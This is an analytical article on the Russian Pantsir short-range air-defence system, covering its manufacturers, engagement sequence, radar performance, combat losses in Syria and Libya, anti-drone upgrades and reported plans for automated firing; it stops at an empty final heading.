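# Rostec's High Precision Systems and automation in the Pantsir air-defence system

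## The makers and how Pantsir engages a target, 1990 to 2012

Pantsir is a Russian short-range air-defence system that puts radars, cameras, missiles and guns on one vehicle, usually an eight-wheeled truck. It shoots at aircraft, helicopters, cruise missiles, guided bombs and drones that come within about 20 km. Two or three people operate it. Its Russian name means armour or a shell, and NATO calls it the SA-22 Greyhound.

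Russian forces place Pantsir close to whatever they want to protect, so that it can catch targets that longer-range systems have missed. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 10 km in 40 seconds, and in that time the crew and the machine have to find it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire. Computers speed up most of this work, but they can also speed up a mistake. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, notes that Russian air-defence operators have shot down friendly aircraft and a civilian airliner when they were isolated, exhausted or facing several threats at once. It therefore matters which steps of an engagement Pantsir performs by itself and which it leaves to the crew.

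### The companies

The KBP Instrument Design Bureau in Tula, south of Moscow, designed Pantsir. KBP belongs to High Precision Systems, a holding company of the Russian state corporation Rostec. According to Interfax's *Russia's Vysokotochniye Kompleksy credited with fruitful integration of resources*, Rostec set up the holding and registered it in February 2009, when KBP had been working on Pantsir for almost two decades. In 2012 Rostec cut the number of its holdings to 13 and, according to its *History of the company*, moved the Design Bureau of Machine-Building, which makes the Iskander-M ballistic missile, into High Precision Systems. By 2024 Rostec counted more than 15 companies in the holding.

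KBP oversees the assembly and programming of Pantsir and builds its fire-control radar, which tracks a chosen target with a narrow beam. According to RUSI, other firms supply most of the rest. The Central Design Bureau of Automation, also in Tula, produces the search radar, which scans the whole sky. NPO PKRV in Moscow supplies the central processor and the mathematical software for missile guidance. NPO GIPO in Kazan assembles the cameras, and the Sozvezdiye concern in Voronezh provides the communications equipment. Tulamashzavod supplies the guns, Tulatochmash does much of the missile work, and the Metallist plant in Serpukhov supplies the motors that point the turret. All three are KBP's sister companies within High Precision Systems. Army Technology, however, names the Ulyanovsk Mechanical Plant as the manufacturer of the complete vehicle.

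Western sanctions hit KBP before its parent company, High Precision Systems. The US Treasury blocked KBP's assets on 16 July 2014, during the first months of the conflict in eastern Ukraine. At the same time, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added KBP to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to sell it American goods and should expect a refusal. That September the Treasury restricted Rostec's access to debt financing. The US imposed blocking sanctions on High Precision Systems on 24 March 2022. K&L Gates' *US Imposes Further Rounds of Sanctions on Russia* (2022) describes that round as covering 48 defence companies. A document of the Council of the EU (2024) also lists the holding, under the spelling "Wysokototschnye Kompleksi", among firms that support Russia's military. These measures matter directly for Pantsir's cameras because GIPO historically relied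 on French sensors. RUSI reports signs that GIPO still draws on a stock of parts from before 2022.

### From the 1990 requirement to Russian service

Pantsir began as an attempt to put the army's Tunguska on wheels. Tunguska, a tracked vehicle with guns and missiles, entered service in 1982 to fight attack helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The defence analyst Kopp (2009), in *KBP 2K22/2K22M/M1 Tunguska*, a technical report on both weapons, dates the Pantsir project to 1990, when the Soviet air-defence forces wanted something to guard their long-range S-300 surface-to-air missile batteries. Older Soviet systems mostly fired from fixed sites protected by bunkers and earth walls. The newer S-300 batteries survived by moving often, but they had no such protection once an enemy found them. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and British missiles that home on radar emissions knocked out Iraq's Soviet-made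 batteries within days, which made the danger obvious.

The tracked Tunguska was too slow to keep up with S-300 trucks, and its hull had little room for extra missiles. KBP therefore enlarged the missile, moved the weapon to a truck and showed a prototype in 1995. The prototype could not fire on the move, which the customer found unacceptable, and state funding collapsed. KBP continued the work with its own money. It discarded much of what it had inherited from Tunguska, redesigned the turret and replaced the radars.

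Army Technology records that the United Arab Emirates ordered Pantsir in May 2000, long before the Russian military committed to it. The design was not yet settled. Kopp writes that in 2004, with cancellation expected, a revised requirement called for a fire-control radar that could handle more targets at once. He links the change to American satellite-guided bombs. An aircraft can release eight of the smallest ones at a time, enough to overwhelm the earlier radar in one pass. In 2005 and 2006 KBP turned to a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, so it can switch between targets without moving the antenna.

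Russia formally adopted the system, as Pantsir-S1, in November 2012. *Pantsir S-1*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, instead puts the start of development in 1989 and entry into service in 2003. The 2003 date is hard to reconcile with the fact that KBP was still replacing the radar in 2005. CSIS also gives a different account of the system's purpose, saying that Pantsir was first meant to protect airfields, missile silos and command centres, and was used to protect ground forces and S-300 batteries only after the Soviet Union fell.

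### One engagement, step by step

An engagement starts with the search radar, a flat antenna about 1.8 metres wide that turns once every two or four seconds. The computer links the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, a running estimate of an object's position, speed and direction. Kopp says the radar needs two seconds to start a track. According to CSIS, it can track up to 20 aircraft-sized objects at a time.

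The vehicle then performs identification friend or foe. It sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an airliner carries no Russian military transponder and a Russian aircraft may have a broken one.

If several unidentified tracks remain, the crew or the computer has to rank them. A simple way is to divide each object's distance by its closing speed and deal first with the one due to arrive soonest. A cruise missile 10 km away and closing at 250 m/s would arrive in 40 seconds, while a drone 5 km away and closing at 50 m/s would take 100, so the missile comes first although it is twice as far away. KBP's sales material does not give Pantsir's actual ranking rule.

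The search radar's track is good enough to rank targets but too coarse to steer a missile. Kopp cites an error of 15 to 18 minutes of arc in azimuth, or 44 to 52 metres at a distance of 10 km, while the missile's fuse works within about 7 metres of the target. So the computer passes the coordinates to the fire-control radar, whose cited angular errors amount to only 2 or 3 metres at 10 km. This radar searches a small region around the coordinates. According to Kopp, it has a 90 percent chance of finding the target within one second, even if the coordinates are off by 2.5 degrees or 200 metres. While scanning, it can track nine targets moving at between 10 and 1,100 m/s. Small quadcopters can hover or fly slower than the lower limit, which is 36 km/h.

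The electro-optical channel can take over this precise tracking. It has a thermal camera to track the target and an infrared sensor to track the missile. It emits nothing an enemy could detect, and radar jamming does not affect it. Kopp cites ranges of 17 to 26 km against an F-16 fighter and 11 to 14 km against cruise missiles. Rain, fog and cloud shorten these ranges.

After launch, a booster accelerates the standard missile, the 57E6, to about 1,300 m/s in two seconds and drops away, and the rest of the missile coasts. The missile has no seeker, so it relies on command guidance from the ground. The fire-control radar measures the directions to the target and to a beacon on the missile. The computer calculates the difference and radios steering commands that keep the missile on the straight line from the vehicle to the target. A proximity fuse sets off the 20 kg warhead when the missile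 passes close enough.

The missile has no seeker, which keeps it cheap, but the vehicle must track the target until impact, and each target occupies one guidance channel for that whole time. KBP claims four channels within a 90-degree sector, three using radar and one using a camera. Defense Update's *Pantsir S1 Air Defense System* lists two, probably because it describes an earlier configuration.

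The missile also has a minimum range. KBP's specification puts it at 1.2 km, while Rostec's *The Pantsyr System* (2025) and CSIS both give 1.5 km. Figures of this order are plausible, because a missile that accelerates evenly to 1,300 m/s in two seconds has travelled 1.3 km when its booster separates. The guns, which have a range of up to 4 km, engage anything closer. Together they fire about 80 rounds per second, so the full load of 1,400 rounds lasts roughly 17 seconds. Valery Slugin, Pantsir's chief designer, regards the guns as a last resort. "We try not to allow a target to approach the gunfire range," he told the Russian news agency TASS in an interview that Laskin (2020) reports. He also said that a full load of missiles and shells is enough for about 20 targets or more. Pantsir carries twelve missiles, so the guns would have to shoot down at least eight of those targets.

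### What the radar figures imply

How far off a radar can detect something depends on its radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects radar. The dependence is weak. A radar's signal spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Turned around, this means that detection range grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

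$$R_2 = R_1\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^{1/4}$$

An object with a tenth of the cross-section is therefore detectable at 56 percent of the distance. The table compares the ranges Kopp cites with those calculated from this rule, starting from 47 km at one square metre.

| Radar cross-section | Search radar, cited by Kopp | Search radar, by the fourth-root rule | Fire-control radar, cited by Kopp |
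|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m² | 36 km | 56 km | 24 km |
| 1 m² | 47 km | 47 km | 21 km |
| 0.1 m² | 26 km | 26 km | 10 km |
| 0.03 m² | – | 20 km | 7 km |
| 0.01 m² | – | 15 km | – |

The 36 km in the top row comes from a separate set of figures that Kopp found for particular kinds of target. Kopp remarks on the "notable inconsistencies" between the two sets. The small fighter in the second set has twice the cross-section of the 47 km target in the first, so it should be detectable further away, but its listed range is 11 km shorter. The second set also gives 20 km for a cruise missile and 12 km for a radar-homing missile, both with a cross-section of 0.1 square metres, where the first set has 26 km. If 36 km at two square metres is the sounder starting point, the fourth-root rule gives 17 km at 0.1 square metres and less than 10 km at 0.01. CSIS's range of 32 to 36 km for aircraft-sized targets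 fits these lower figures better, and the 47 km figure looks like a best case.

For small targets, the fire-control radar is the tighter limit. Its range is 10 km against a radar cross-section of 0.1 square metres, which scales to between 5 and 6 km at 0.01 square metres. Slugin told TASS that Pantsir was destroying small targets at 5 to 7 km, which is close to this estimate.

These distances determine how much time the operator has. If the fire-control radar picks up a cruise missile at 10 km and the missile flies straight at the vehicle at 250 m/s, it takes about 35 seconds to cover the 8.8 km to the 1.2 km minimum range. A drone picked up at 7 km and flying at 50 m/s takes 116 seconds to reach the same point. Defense Update gives Pantsir's reaction time as 4 to 6 seconds, compared with 8 for Tunguska. In six seconds the cruise missile comes 1.5 km closer and the drone 300 metres. An operator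 can usually take another ten seconds to check the identification of a single drone, but with a cruise missile those ten seconds use up more than a quarter of the time available.

All of this leaves out terrain and clutter. Hills, trees and buildings hide low-flying objects, and ground echoes can mask a weak radar return, so real warning times are often shorter. Engagement range also depends on the target's direction. CSIS gives a maximum of 12 km against subsonic cruise missiles, and half that for targets that cross the vehicle's front instead of approaching it.

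### How vehicles share targets

A single Pantsir can carry out the whole sequence alone, but the usual unit is a battery of up to six vehicles joined by a digital data link. One vehicle can lead the battery by searching for targets, assigning them and sending their coordinates to the others, which then find and engage them with their own fire-control radars. A separate command post can assign the targets instead, and it can use data from a larger early-warning radar. In KBP's scheme, a regimental command post directs up to three battalions in this way.

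Sharing coordinates keeps two vehicles from wasting missiles on the same target. It also lets a vehicle that receives coordinates from elsewhere keep its search radar off. This helps conceal the vehicle because, according to RUSI, an enemy can generally detect a radar from 50 percent farther away than the radar's own range. Pantsir crews can wait with the search radar off and then ambush a target.

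Rostec multiplies four targets per vehicle by four vehicles to get 16 simultaneous engagements. That total holds only if the attackers are spread across the vehicles' sectors. If all 16 come from one side, some vehicles may have to turn their turrets or may be too far away to help.

The link also passes on errors. A crew that receives a target from a command post will tend to assume that someone there has already identified it, so one wrong label can reach six launchers. Cutting the link would not solve the problem, because RUSI found that operators make some of their worst mistakes when isolated.

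### What "automatic" means here

"Automatic" can describe very different degrees of machine control. At the lowest, the machine tracks a target and steers a missile without anyone working a joystick. Pantsir certainly does this. No crew could steer missiles at four targets by hand, and Tunguska's missile already had an automatic guidance loop.

Automatic choice of target and weapon goes further. The computer selects which track to engage and whether to use a missile or the guns, though its selection may only be a suggestion to an operator. Firing without human consent is a separate ability, in which the system launches a missile without anyone having approved that shot. A system can have the first two abilities and still require a person to press the button.

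The maker and the state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, use the word "automatic" loosely. KBP's specification lists "automatic and semi-automatic firing modes" for the guns without describing the operator's role in either. Army Technology mentions an "automatic combat capability" that lets Pantsir operate autonomously or as a separate unit, which seems to mean that it can work without other vehicles, not without its crew. In a 2025 Janes interview, a Rosoboronexport official used "automatic and semi-automatic" to describe the camera system of a later variant, the Pantsir-S1M. Rostec describes "fully automated operation" only for the naval version, and specifies a crew of two or three for the land-based Pantsir-S1.

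Even the strongest of these phrases leaves unclear whether an operator has to approve each launch or only switch the mode on, whether the crew can stop an engagement once it has begun, and what the computer does with an aircraft that fails to answer the friend-or-foe query.

The reaction time of 4 to 6 seconds is only a partial guide to how long the crew has to deliberate, because Defense Update does not say when it starts. The search radar takes two seconds to start a track, and the fire-control radar takes one second to find the target. If the reaction time is measured from first detection, that leaves one to three seconds to identify the target, choose a weapon and launch. A person can press a button in that time but can hardly assess an ambiguous aircraft. If it is measured from a later point, such as when the crew has picked a target, the crew could have deliberated for any length of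 time beforehand.

None of these degrees of automation requires machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. An engineer can write the whole sequence as fixed rules: drop any target that answers the query correctly, sort the rest by time to arrival, discard those out of reach, and use a missile beyond 1.5 km and the guns at closer range. Tunguska prototypes had a digital control computer in 1980. Rostec calls the naval Pantsir's control system "intelligent", but does not describe any part of the system that learns from data.

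## Combat in Syria and Libya, 2012 to 2022

Syrian crews used Pantsir in combat before Russia had formally adopted it. On 22 June 2012 Syria shot down a Turkish RF-4E, a reconnaissance version of the Phantom, off its coast near Latakia. Press reports credited a Pantsir, and Frantzman (2020) treats that as established in *How did Turkish UAVs outmaneuver Russia's Pantsir air defense in Libya*. KBP had designed the system for targets like the Phantom, a large crewed aircraft, but over the next ten years Pantsir crews mostly faced smaller objects, from home-made drones to cruise missiles.

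### Drones at Khmeimim

Russia sent its own Pantsirs to Syria in 2015 to guard Khmeimim, its main airbase there. In late December 2017, according to a Rosoboronexport press release, the defence minister Sergei Shoigu listed Pantsir among the weapons that had kept intruders out of the security zones around Russia's bases. On the night of 5 January 2018 militants sent 13 home-made drones against those bases. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* cites the Russian Defence Ministry as saying that ten drones flew at Khmeimim and three at the naval facility in Tartus. The ministry said Pantsir destroyed seven, and electronic warfare units, which jam or deceive radio links and navigation, intercepted the other six. The pictures it published of downed drones are good evidence that the attack happened and that at least some drones failed, but they cannot confirm how many Pantsir destroyed and how many were jammed.

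By November 2018, Viktor Murakhovsky, who writes for the Russian military magazine Arsenal of the Fatherland, had posted that in Syria Pantsir had proved "practically incapable of detecting low-speed and small-sized targets" and regularly mistook birds for targets. The post then disappeared, according to The National Interest's *Does Russia's Anti-Drone Pantsir S1 System Even Work?* (2019). StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2018) relays unofficial reports that Tor-M2U, another Russian short-range system, hit drones at Khmeimim while Pantsir's missiles all missed. Those reports are second-hand and contradict the ministry's claim of seven kills.

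Missing drones and chasing birds are related problems. Radars generally separate moving objects from the ground by their speed, and a small, slow drone looks much like a bird. A filter set to reject birds also rejects some drones, while relaxing it lets birds through as targets. A computer that chose targets and fired by itself would have the same problem and could waste some of the system's twelve missiles on birds.

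The designer Slugin gave the closest thing to an official reply in January 2020, in TASS's *Russian Pantsir-S air defense takes down some 100 drones around the world*. He said that militants had at first tied up to ten bombs to each drone, which made it easy to see on radar. They later cut the load to two and flew the drones much more slowly, and KBP "had to apply some effort" to make the system cope. Slugin thus conceded much of Murakhovsky's criticism, but he also said in the interview, which Laskin cites, that changes to the radar and missile had since solved the problem. Meta-Defense's *Russia present the next evolutions of the Pantsir anti-aircraft system* (2020) also connects those changes to early reports of poor performance.

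Slugin said Pantsir had shot down about 100 drones, "maybe more", in Syria and elsewhere. According to a Russian report carried in Army Recognition's *Russia designs robotic Pantsir-S for air defense*, the system shot down 16 drones and 54 rockets in its first two years of combat in Syria. If both figures are right, it shot down more than 80 other drones later or outside Syria. Slugin gave no breakdown by date, place or type of drone, so outsiders cannot check his total.

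### The cruise missile strike of 14 April 2018

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at targets in Syria. Syrian radars tracked 103 objects between 3.42 and 5.10 a.m., according to a Russian Defence Ministry briefing that the blog Thai Military and Asian Region (2018) reposted. Russia said Syrian crews had intercepted 71 of them, 23 with Pantsir. The Pentagon said Syria had not shot down any of the missiles.

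The two accounts differ by too much for differences in counting to explain. The radar count cannot show which is right, because tracking an object shows only that it arrived, not whether it was shot down. The Russian figure can be roughly checked, however. Army Recognition reports that Pantsir shot down 23 of 25 targets, while in another version of the claim it fired 25 missiles and scored 23 hits. Published estimates of the missile's chance of a kill range from 70 to 90 percent. With 25 independent shots, the chance of 23 or more hits is about one in two at 90 percent and about one in a hundred at 70 percent. The second version is therefore plausible only if Syrian crews matched the best published figure, at night and against low-flying missiles. The first version is easier to believe, because the crews could have fired two missiles at many of the targets.

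### Pantsirs hit in Syria

On 10 May 2018 an Israeli missile struck a Syrian Pantsir at Mezzeh military airport in Damascus, and a video spread on Twitter. Al Sharq Strategic Research's *How Reliable are Russian Air Defence Systems* (2021) calls the attack the first real test of Syria's Russian air defences and says Pantsir could protect neither the airport nor itself. Slugin, however, told Laskin's source that the crew had destroyed eight targets and used up their ammunition, then left the vehicle and waited outside for a reloading truck. He thought their fatal mistake was not driving the vehicle away at once.

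Photographs of the damaged vehicle fit Slugin's claim that it had run out of ammunition. Only his account supports the eight kills, but the number is possible. Crews usually fire two missiles at each target, so twelve missiles would cover six targets, and single shots or the guns could account for two more. Even if Slugin is right, Al Sharq's criticism is still partly valid, because every launcher eventually has to reload and a working defence has another launcher covering it when it does.

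Israel's military said it destroyed two more Pantsirs near Damascus on 21 January 2019. Frantzman writes that the Pantsirs lost to Israeli strikes in Syria appear to have been switched off, but he does not discuss each loss individually.

A larger dispute followed in February and March 2020, when Turkey attacked Syrian government forces in Idlib province. Defence Blog's *Erdogan claims at least 8 Pantsir air defense systems destroyed in Syria* reports President Erdogan's statement that Turkish drones had destroyed eight Pantsirs. Russian media called Turkey's footage computer-generated, but on 10 March the Russian Defence Ministry confirmed damage to two systems and said repairs were almost finished. Frantzman writes that Russia admitted the two were "destroyed", although the ministry confirmed only damage. He also notes that the footage shows missiles striking the vehicles from behind. Since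 the fire-control radar covers only the sector the turret faces, a hit from the rear suggests that the crew either never saw the attacker or did not turn the turret in time.

Rear Admiral Vadim Kulit, deputy head of Russia's reconciliation centre in Syria, said Syrian crews had stopped 7 of 8, 21 of 24, 8 of 12 and 10 of 12 missiles in four Israeli strikes between July and November 2021, a total of 46 of 56, or 82 percent. He credited the 8 of 12 to Pantsir alone and the rest to Pantsir and Buk, a longer-range system. Kulit also said a Syrian Pantsir had shot down a militant drone over Hama on 27 July, according to TASS's *Syria's air defense uses Pantsyr-S to down drone launched by militants*.

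### Libya

In Libya's civil war, Turkey backed the UN-recognised government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's forces in the east, which the United Arab Emirates and Russia supported. Satellite images show that a Pantsir was at Haftar's Jufra airbase by 19 April 2019. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2019) traced it to the Emirates by its truck, a German MAN SX45, because no other country mounts Pantsir on that model. The panel found that the Emirates had broken the UN arms embargo.

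On 21 November 2019, air defences on Haftar's side in Libya shot down an American surveillance drone. Al-Atrush (2021) writes in The Africa Report that the weapon was a Pantsir. The US military had cleared the flight with "appropriate government officials", according to DW. General Stephen Townsend, the head of US Africa Command, believed the operators "didn't know" the drone was American, Defence Blog reports. His command could not tell whether the operators were Russian contractors or Haftar's own men.

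The heaviest losses came the following spring. Between 16 and 20 May 2020 the Tripoli government claimed to have destroyed nine Pantsirs and captured one. Its spokesman listed seven on 20 May alone, but an official on Haftar's side denied that any had been lost. T-Intelligence's *Lethal Stalkers* (2020) examined the footage and photographs strike by strike. It found videos of seven strikes and proof of five hits, which destroyed four vehicles and damaged one.

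Two of the five vehicles were in aircraft shelters at al-Watiya, an airbase south-west of Tripoli. A drone struck the third on a trailer south of Sirte after its transporter stopped. The fourth was driving through a road junction near Tarhuna with its air-defence system switched off. Only the fifth, also reportedly near Tarhuna, had its radar turning. The two remaining videos show missiles hitting hangars at Tarhuna, but no Pantsir is visible. The Tripoli government released no pictures for its last three claims.

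Haftar's forces abandoned al-Watiya on 18 May and left the damaged Pantsir behind, along with a makeshift user manual. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), an armed group took the vehicle to Zuwarah. After negotiations, it went to Mitiga airport in Tripoli, where Turkish forces guarded it to prevent accidental firing. The United States then flew it out of the country, which the panel judged another breach of the embargo. CSIS reports that the flight went to Ramstein Air Base in Germany in June 2020, but that it left from Zuwarah rather than Mitiga.

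Pantsirs remained in use after these losses. By July 2020 the Russian private military company Wagner was operating Pantsirs on Russian KamAZ trucks. The UN panel credits these systems, along with newly arrived MiG-29 and Su-24 jets, with bringing the front to a stand-off. Janes later saw both the Emirati and the KamAZ versions in a parade of Haftar's forces.

On 22 August 2022 an American MQ-9 Reaper drone came down near Benghazi. Haftar's forces said they had shot it down because it had no permission to fly there, while US Africa Command said it had coordinated the flight, according to Libya Security Monitor's *US drone shot down in Benghazi, LNA claims responsibility* (2022). The command described the loss only as a crash, according to Military Times' *Military investigating Air Force drone that crashed in Libya* (2022). Some accounts credit a Pantsir, but UAS Vision reports a shoulder-fired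 missile, so the loss cannot safely be counted as a Pantsir kill.

### Jamming, drones and artillery together

Pantsir had the range to shoot down Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones before they could attack, but its crews may have had less than a minute to do so. The TB2 is a slow target with a 12-metre wingspan. Pantsir's missiles reach 20 km, and Frantzman puts the range of the glide bombs the TB2 used in Libya at about 8 km. A drone flying at 40 m/s needs five minutes to cross the 12 km in between. But if the TB2 has a radar cross-section of 0.1 square metres, the fire-control radar detects it only at 10 km, which leaves the crew 50 seconds before the drone can release a weapon.

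Turkey narrowed that margin further with Koral, a truck-mounted jammer. The Washington Institute notes that Koral protected Mitiga airport and is advertised as able to jam Pantsir's radars. Jamming favours the attacker because the jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while a radar echo weakens with the fourth power. A low-power jammer can therefore hide a distant drone until the drone comes close to the radar.

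According to an analysis published by the Middle East Institute in Washington, electronic warfare units located Pantsirs from a distance by their radar emissions. If the units managed to jam a radar, they passed its position to drone operators, who attacked. If they did not, long-range artillery fired at the position instead. Pantsir crews could avoid being located this way by switching off their radar, but they then lost most of their warning of an attack.

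Many crews chose to switch off their radar and rely on the passive electro-optical channel. Only one of the four guidance channels that KBP claims uses a camera, so a vehicle without radar can engage only one target at a time. A camera that can identify a drone many kilometres away also has a narrow field of view, so without the search radar someone has to tell the crew where to point it. The Middle East Institute analysis found that switching to the cameras helped crews survive and hit targets, while the UN panel reports that Pantsirs suffered heavy losses even in this passive mode. These accounts can both be true if the cameras worked better than a jammed radar but not well enough to prevent heavy losses.

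### Why the vehicles were lost

| Loss | State of the vehicle | Would more automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Mezzeh, May 2018: one | Out of ammunition and left in position, according to Slugin | No; it had nothing to fire |
| Near Damascus, January 2019: two, by Israel's count | Probably switched off, according to Frantzman | Only if someone had left it on |
| Idlib, early 2020: two admitted, eight claimed | Struck from behind, possibly jammed | Perhaps, by turning the turret sooner |
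| Al-Watiya, May 2020: two | Parked in shelters | No |
| South of Sirte, May 2020: one | On a trailer | No |
| Tarhuna, May 2020: one | Driving, switched off | Very little |
| Tarhuna, May 2020: one | Radar turning, possibly jammed | Perhaps, if the radar could see the drone |

Four of the five confirmed hits in Libya were on vehicles that were not operating at the time. The sample is small, and the attackers chose which videos to release, but T-Intelligence concludes that Turkish drones followed the Pantsirs for long periods and waited for such moments. It also cites the crews, a mix of Wagner contractors and poorly trained Libyans, as a factor. Isolation is harder to prove as a cause, since no source shows that a particular vehicle was lost because its data link had failed. Still, a nearby vehicle on watch could have covered most of those in the table.

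An automated Pantsir could in principle stay on watch while its crew slept, but in Libya its radar would have had to transmit around the clock while Koral searched for its signals. Army Recognition reported in 2019 that Russian Defence Ministry sources had concluded that Pantsir needed more automation and planned a robotic version with only a driver on board. Its computer would identify targets, choose between missile and gun, and fire. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian expert quoted in the report, justified the idea by citing raids in Syria in which drones and missiles arrived together from several directions. Faster decisions help against such raids, but not when a launcher is out of ammunition or being carried on a trailer. A robotic vehicle would still put fewer people at risk.

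Automatic firing would also have made the mistake of November 2019 easier to repeat. An American drone cannot answer a Russian friend-or-foe query, so a computer that treated a missing reply as hostile would have shot it down too. Automatic firing might even have endangered Haftar's own side. A US official told Al-Atrush that export Pantsirs lack the database of codes for Russia's air force, and from May 2020 Wagner was flying Russian-supplied jets over territory that the Emirati Pantsirs defended.

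## Changes made against drones, 2018 to 2026

In a January 2020 interview, Valery Slugin described two problems with using Pantsir against drones. Small, slow targets are hard for any radar to find, and the standard missile is wasteful against them. Pantsir was hitting small drones at 5 to 7 km with a missile built to reach 20 km. Laskin quotes him as asking why the missile needed such powerful engines and "so much explosives". Each vehicle also carried too few missiles. It held twelve, and the January 2018 raid on Russia's Syrian bases involved thirteen drones.

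Slugin credited changes to the radar and missile with solving the first problem, but described them only vaguely. He said that the radar could now track faint targets precisely, and that the system could deal even with a Phantom, a hobby quadcopter about a foot across. A radar can generally pick up a weaker echo by dwelling longer on each patch of sky, but that slows the scan. Rostec's *High-Precision Systems has Delivered the Pantsyr C Anti-Aircraft Missile and Gun Systems* (2024) mentions unspecified modifications that improve performance against drones, projectiles and missiles.

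To reduce the waste, Slugin proposed a missile as long as the standard one but thin enough for four to fit in one slot. A vehicle with twelve slots could then carry 48. (Laskin reports him as saying that 48 would fit on one side alone, which must be a mistake, since the six slots on each side would hold 24.) He expected the missile in three to four years. KBP showed it at an arms fair in Riyadh in early 2024, roughly on time, and in June 2025 Rostec announced the first deliveries to the Russian defence ministry (Rostec, 2025).

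He also wanted the resupply truck to carry 24 standard missiles and launch them itself, using target data from another Pantsir. A model of a similar vehicle, the Pantsir-SM-TBM, appeared in 2022. According to *Pantsir Packed With Drone-Intercepting Mini Missiles Unveiled By Russia* (Trevithick, 2024), the vehicle carries 24 missiles and has no search radar, and it is unclear how far the project has progressed.

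### New sensors on the SM and S1M

KBP unveiled the Pantsir-SM, a modernised vehicle, at the Army 2019 exhibition outside Moscow, alongside a scale model of the export version, the Pantsir-S1M. According to Cazalet (2019), the S1M uses the fire-control radar of the naval Pantsir-ME and can launch a faster, longer-range missile as well as the old one. Slugin put the new missile's speed at Mach 5 or more. That speed is of little use against drones but suits the heavier targets KBP listed at the 2021 Dubai Airshow, which included short-range ballistic missiles and artillery rockets (White, 2021).

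*Aero India 2025* (Majumdar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the S1M's sensors, which came from a Rosoboronexport official. The official said the search radar can track up to 40 targets and has a range of 80 km, compared with CSIS figures of 20 targets and 32 to 36 km for the older system. The official did not say what size of target the 80 km applies to. If it is a fighter with a radar cross-section of two square metres, the range against a drone of 0.01 square metres would be about 21 km, because range scales with the fourth root of cross-section. This is roughly twice the older radar's range against the same drone.

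The fire-control radar guides four missiles at four targets within a 90-degree sector. It works at 18 to 27 GHz, a wavelength of one to two centimetres. With waves this short, a small antenna can form a narrow beam, which helps the radar separate a low drone from the ground, but rain weakens them more than it weakens longer waves.

The electro-optical channel tracks one target at a time, out to 26 km, and guides one missile. It can search automatically or semi-automatically. The official did not define these terms, but in automatic search the camera presumably sweeps a sector and the software picks out a target, while in semi-automatic search the operator does part of this. Automatic search would help crews who switch off their radar and rely on the camera, as crews did in Libya.

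KBP presented the S1M as an export model, but Russia uses it too. Белкин (2026), in *"Панцири" под Москвой оснастили ракетами "Гвоздь" против дронов*, describes a Telegram channel's photographs of an S1M on a tower near Moscow. The system carried four standard missiles and packs of the small ones, which Russians call Gvozd, or "nail".

### Two plans for more automation

In 2018 and 2019 the Russian newspaper Izvestia, citing the Defence Ministry and sources inside it, reported two plans that, unlike better sensors, would have changed the crew's role.

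The first planned change was to the command posts above Pantsir in the chain of command. Russian Aviation's *Russia's S-400 and Pantsir-S air defense systems to get major AI boost* (2018) cites an Izvestia report from early May 2018 on the first tests of an automated control system with "elements of artificial intelligence". The system would link S-300 and S-400 batteries, Pantsirs and radars. Until then, officers at regimental or divisional command posts had collected and analysed each system's data themselves. According to Army Recognition's *Russia successfully tests IA-equipped air defense automatic control system* (2018), the new software would sort targets into single objects and groups, determine their type, course and threat level, and recommend to the commander which weapons to use. The ministry had tried it on one regiment that spring and expected to field it within the year.

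Part of this plan was carried out. At the Ashuluk range in southern Russia in 2018, an automatic system divided targets between an S-400 and Pantsirs during two simulated mass attacks, assigning those that imitated ballistic missiles to the S-400 and the low-flying and small ones to the Pantsirs. The exercise then became part of the exams that air-defence units sit twice a year, according to Army Recognition's *Single automatic control to link Russian air defense*. That article describes networked command posts but does not mention artificial intelligence, so it may concern a different system or the same one under a plainer description. Army Recognition's *Russia tests new mobile radar with artificial intelligence* uses the phrase "artificial intelligence elements" again, but for a long-range radar that was to become the main element of the automatic control system. It is unclear whether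 the software tested in spring 2018 ever entered service, or what its "elements" did that fixed rules could not.

The second plan was a robotic Pantsir with only a driver on board. The ministry's sources told Izvestia that they had approved the technical requirements but could not give a deadline. Army Recognition reported that the vehicle would combine its own radar picture with data from ground radars, ships, helicopters, drones and early-warning aircraft, and that no operator would intervene. Meta-Defense's *Russia would develop a robotic Pantsir anti-aircraft system* (2019), drawing on Izvestia, instead describes a higher command controlling the vehicle over a secure data link. The difference is large because an officer using that link could still approve or forbid a launch.

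It is not publicly known whether KBP built a prototype of the robotic vehicle. Rostec's delivery announcements of October 2024, September 2025, and March and August 2026 cover only the Pantsir-S and the Pantsir-SMD, a stationary version with a remote operator. The Pantsir-SMD thus shares the robotic vehicle's purpose of keeping people out of danger, but is simpler.

Rostec claims the most automation for the naval Pantsir-ME. "All the system processes are automated, the crew ensures only supervision and control," its chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said in a statement carried by Aviation & Defence Universe (2017). "Supervision" could mean approving each launch or only being able to stop one. One command module directs up to four gun-and-missile modules, each able to engage four targets. The statement also includes the advertising claim that the probability of protecting the ship is "virtually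 equal to 1".

There is good reason to automate an air-defence system further on a ship than on a truck. A radar 15 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away, and at 700 m/s the missile covers that distance in 36 seconds. Fewer airliners and friendly aircraft also fly low over the open sea than over a city. The truck-mounted S1M has the same fire-control radar as the naval ME, so any difference in how far the two automate an engagement probably comes from the software and the operating rules.

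### The Pantsir-SMD-E

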